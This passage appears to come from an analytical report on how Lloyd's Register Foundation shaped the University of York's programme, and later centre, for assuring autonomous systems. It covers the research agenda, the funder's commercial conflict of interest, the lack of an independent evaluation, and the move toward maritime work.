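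Kelly also asked what criteria an autonomous system should meet to be accepted, which is partly a social question. Driverless cars might cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers do, but kill some people whom a human driver would have avoided. Engineers can estimate both numbers, but they cannot decide for everyone else whether the trade-off is acceptable.

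## How far the Foundation shaped the research agenda

In September 2018 Kelly described the Programme as "a response to the review". If so, the review's nine priorities should be recognisable in the Programme's plans. The table traces each priority from 2016, through the Foundation's 2017 call, to Kelly's overview of the Programme. "Kept" means that the Programme took on much the same task, "changed" means that it kept the subject but changed the aim or the intended users, and "absent" means that Kelly did not mention the priority in the overview. The labels are judgements, since neither the Foundation nor York has published such a comparison.

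| Priority in 2016 | Rank in the 2017 call | The Programme in September 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance of learning systems | Primary | Core research on assuring AI and on learning in operation | Kept |
| Asset self-certification | Primary | No strand or project | Absent |
| Software integrity | Primary | Barriers on verification, monitoring and limits to behaviour | Changed |
| Shared curation of robots' knowledge | Primary | Body of Knowledge, written for people | Changed |
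| Open data standards | Other | Nothing | Absent |
| Open data sets | Other | Nothing | Absent |
| Cybersecurity | Other | Nothing | Absent |
| Ethical frameworks and public trust | Other | Barrier on risk acceptance | Changed |
| Skills | Other | Education and training for professionals | Kept |

Three of the Foundation's four primary topics survived in some form, compared with two of the other five. This is roughly consistent with the Foundation's ranking having mattered, but nine topics are too few to prove it. Kelly's slides were also only an outline, so individual projects may still have touched on topics missing from them, such as cybersecurity.

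### Three of the priorities

York's research matched what Lane's group had asked for most closely on the assurance of learning systems. The group wanted a detailed investigation of how to certify a machine that keeps learning, and York made this part of its core research. The team was starting with deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and hoped to extend the results to other techniques.

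The Foundation probably did not give York the idea of studying software that alters itself. Calinescu and colleagues were publishing on the subject before the Foundation is known to have chosen York. The university would probably have pursued it anyway, though more slowly and with less money. The Foundation influenced this work mainly by choosing a group that already wanted to do what the review recommended.

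The idea of "shared curation" changed so much between Lloyd's Register Foundation's review and the programme's research agenda that the link between the two may be a coincidence. In the review, the Foundation described a general-purpose robot that arrives at an industrial site and connects to a store of knowledge about the site. The robot would download the maintenance history, the procedures and a list of places that probably needed attention, and developers could write apps that used the same store. The knowledge had to be in a form that a machine could act on.

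York's Body of Knowledge is guidance for engineers and regulators, not something a robot could use. The idea more likely came from the workshops of March 2017, where participants asked for an authoritative framework that would work across industries, than from the review. Many professions call their reference works a "body of knowledge", so York did not need the review to suggest the name.

Self-certification, which the Foundation had put first in its call, disappeared from the research agenda. The closest idea in the Programme was the dynamic safety case. Both replace an occasional judgement with a continuous one, but a self-certifying pressure vessel uses robots to check the steel, while a dynamic safety case uses monitors to check the robot. An owner who wanted to rely on the vessel's own certificate would need both. However, York's interest in dynamic safety cases came from its research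 on software, and nothing published suggests that the team was trying to revive the review's proposal.

Comparing York's 14 critical barriers with the nine priorities set by Lane's group shows more clearly what the university added. Seven barriers have a fairly clear source among the priorities: adaptation, limits to behaviour, monitoring, training and testing AI, validation, verification and risk acceptance. The other seven have no obvious source there: handover, human-robot interaction, explanations, simulation, accident investigation, systems of systems and use across industries. The body of the review discusses some of these, especially handover, but Lane's group had not made them priorities. On this count, York supplied at least half of the detailed agenda, within a subject the Foundation had chosen.

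### Features that suited a charity

Lloyd's Register Foundation may have influenced how the Programme worked more than what it researched. When the Foundation later described its support for the Programme, it named training and education, the Body of Knowledge, and a framework for assuring autonomous technology, all of which are ways of putting research into practice.

York's own interests explain the emphasis on practical application least well. The Foundation's review of 2016/17 listed the grant under "accelerating the application of research". The robotics review had also recommended "living laboratories", real sites such as naval ships or new metro lines where teams could test and demonstrate robots. A research group left to itself would be unlikely to spend nearly half its budget on projects that other organisations mostly led, even though York's researchers had long worked with industry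 and would have wanted real cases to study. Some of the Foundation's earlier hosts had passed on money in a similar way, so this part of the design probably came from the Foundation.

It is less clear how far the Foundation shaped the programme's international reach. The Foundation calls itself a charity with a global role, and its grant to Singapore is consistent with that, but Kelly also had practical reasons for looking abroad. The Foundation's willingness to spend money overseas made it possible to work internationally, and York had good reason to want to.

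It is hard to separate the Foundation's influence on the remaining features from the university's. Free guidance serves a charity's duty to the public, but it also spreads the university's methods and reputation. Work across many industries fits the Foundation's objects, which cover sea, land and air, but it also fits a research group whose notation for safety cases was already used in many industries. Regulators were a natural audience for a charity concerned with technical standards, but York had been advising them for years, and a safety case usually needs a regulator to read it.

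The choice of first projects is evidence against close control by the funder. None of the five demonstrators was maritime, although Lloyd's Register Group began in shipping and still did much of its business there. York had opportunities for a maritime project. Kelly's slides used the sea as a clear example of a global problem, and Kevin Daffey, who welcomed the partnership on Rolls-Royce's behalf when the University of York announced it, was an engineering director in the company's marine business.

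The spread of projects makes it unlikely that anyone was steering the Programme towards the Group's main business, shipping. However, a project outside shipping was not necessarily outside the Group's markets. The first demonstrators included projects in healthcare, manufacturing and the automotive industry, and in 2016 Lloyd's Register Foundation listed all three among the sectors that the Group served.

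### The conflict of interest

Lloyd's Register Group sells assurance, and the charity that owns it was paying for research on how to assure autonomous systems. In 2017, the year of the York grant, the company issued a code for certifying unmanned vessels, according to PortNews' *Lloyd's Register launcheds LR Unmanned Marine Systems Code*. The code was aimed first at small craft, including naval ones. It sets safety goals and lets builders choose how to meet them, using existing standards where there are any and risk assessment where there are none. Lloyd's Register then verifies the result. Research on how to argue that an autonomous system has met a safety goal would be directly useful to a company running such a scheme.

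Lloyd's Register could benefit without anyone behaving improperly. Suppose York finds a good way to show that a ship's navigation software avoids collisions, and maritime regulators adopt it. Shipowners would then need someone to check their evidence, a service the company sells. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024), the company had over 9,000 ships in service on its books, or 16.5% of the market. If it kept that share, it would win about a sixth of the new work. Some of the profit would go to the Foundation, so the charity also stood to gain.

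Self-certification may have dropped off the agenda simply because the workshops brought together people from different industries, who settled on a problem they all shared. The company also had a possible commercial motive for dropping it, because ships and pipelines that inspected themselves might need fewer human surveyors. That motive seems less likely, though, because the Foundation had put the topic at the top of its own call. Lane's group also thought the technology could create value for the assurance industry, and if so, the company lost the research closest to its business.

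One possible reply from the Foundation is that it is separate from the company, Lloyd's Register Group. The company has its own board, and the Foundation's trustees, who approve the largest grants, must serve the public benefit. A description of the company in Maritimes.gr's *UK and Japan align efforts to accelerate maritime autonomy* calls the Foundation "politically and financially independent".

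Lloyd's Register Foundation is legally separate from the Lloyd's Register company, but it regularly hears the company's views. In the year to June 2024, £20.0m of the Foundation's £29.6m income came from the company. Thomas Thune Andersen still chaired both organisations, as he had in 2017, and the same people sat on their two remuneration committees. The boards met twice a year, and according to the accounts, the company "helps inform the Foundation's strategy". Charity law allows a charity to hold an investment for both social and financial returns, and there are good reasons to consult engineers who inspect ships for a living. In a later project with the Alan Turing Institute, the Foundation and the company worked together on a framework for developing autonomous ships.

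A better answer is that York put its guidance online for anyone to use, including the company's competitors. One competitor is DNV, which also classifies ships, meaning it checks them against technical rules. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* announced a £750,000, four-year agreement with York's successor centre in 2025 to develop reusable patterns for safety cases and test them on AI navigation systems. DNV says it had followed York's work for more than a decade, so its interest predates the Foundation's grant.

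Publishing the research helps prevent favouritism towards one certifier, but it does less about a bias towards certification in general, which would benefit both Lloyd's Register and DNV. A funder with no stake in inspection might have put more money into designing machines that need less assurance, such as ones that operate away from people. There is no sign that the Foundation discouraged such work, but it had defined the subject as assurance before York's researchers began.

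As far as outsiders can tell, York ran the calls and chose the projects, and no public document shows the Foundation proposing or vetoing one. Still, a university that hopes for a second grant has a reason to consider what its funder would like. Published minutes of the selection meetings would settle much of the question of the Foundation's influence.

A later episode suggests that the Foundation was willing to pay for inconvenient advice. In 2023/24, Lloyd's Register Foundation commissioned York's experts to assess the wording of a code for autonomous ships while the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, was drafting it. The Foundation reports that their findings contributed to a recognition that the code needed more work before a decision. A company hoping to certify autonomous ships as soon as possible would have had little reason to want a delay.

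### The lack of an outside evaluation

There appears to be no public independent evaluation of the Programme or detailed criticism of the Foundation's role in it. The available assessments come from the partners. The Programme produced its own impact report, which the Foundation publicised in *We are Assuring Autonomy*, and the successor centre wrote the review of the demonstrator projects.

The Foundation has paid for outside evaluations of other work. In 2023/24 its evaluation partner, Technopolis, completed a study of Discovering Safety, the accident-data programme that had received £10m in the same year as York. The evaluators judged it very successful as an exploratory programme but were less sure that it would bring major benefits to society. In a similar study of York, evaluators could have asked whether regulators changed their decisions because of the guidance, and whether the demonstrator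 projects would have gone ahead without the grant. The lack of criticism of the Programme is only mildly reassuring, because many of the people best placed to judge it had worked on its projects.

### From Programme to Centre

By the end of 2023, the Programme had funded its 26 demonstrators. According to the University of York, it had also trained more than 1,000 people and contributed to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. By then the university had made a larger commitment to the subject through its Institute for Safe Autonomy, a £45m research facility. It invited Ruth Boumphrey, who had served on the 2016 review team and since become the Foundation's chief executive, to open the facility.

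The relationship became closer in 2024. McDermid took up the Lloyd's Register Foundation Chair of Safety in January, according to IChemE's conference profile *Professor John A McDermid OBE FREng*. On 29 May the Foundation and the university announced the launch of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which McDermid directs. According to the Foundation's accounts, its first grant was for new knowledge and frameworks for assurance, and its second is for applying those frameworks with industry and other partners, and for skills and education. The Centre has also attracted other funding, including government money for a doctoral training centre.

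Maritime work became more prominent at the same time. The Centre held its first workshop on maritime autonomy in March 2024, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* describes a separate launch event for the sector in London. The Foundation began a new five-year strategy that year with safer maritime systems as one of three priorities, and in its accounts it now described the company's clients as maritime. The Centre may simply have been responding to demand from shipping, but its direction matches the Foundation's more closely than the first five demonstrators did.

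The published sums for the partnership can only partly be reconciled. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists a single value of £13.9m for 2017–2028, which matches the original £10m plus the second award of just under £4m in 360Giving's data. The "£10m partnership" could refer to the original grant, since the Foundation treats the Programme and the Centre as one continuing project. It could also be the Centre's whole budget, in which case about £6m must come from the university or other sources. DNV's announcement links the £10m to the Centre and describes the Programme as earlier work, which slightly favours the second reading. Neither partner has published an account of what the £10m covers.

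The Centre was still active in late 2026. Its website carried a news item, dated 27 October, about two researchers' trip to a congress of maritime pilots in Bali. The website described the Centre as a partnership between Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university, and listed maritime, health and social care, and automotive as priority areas.

The Foundation has meanwhile returned to the foresight review, the method that led it to York. In 2024 it announced plans for a foresight review of AI in safety-critical infrastructure, and in February 2026 it published a preparatory paper on AI safety. This time the Foundation began with a literature review. Unlike the 2016 review, the paper cites work on safety cases, from the UK's AI Security Institute (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026).
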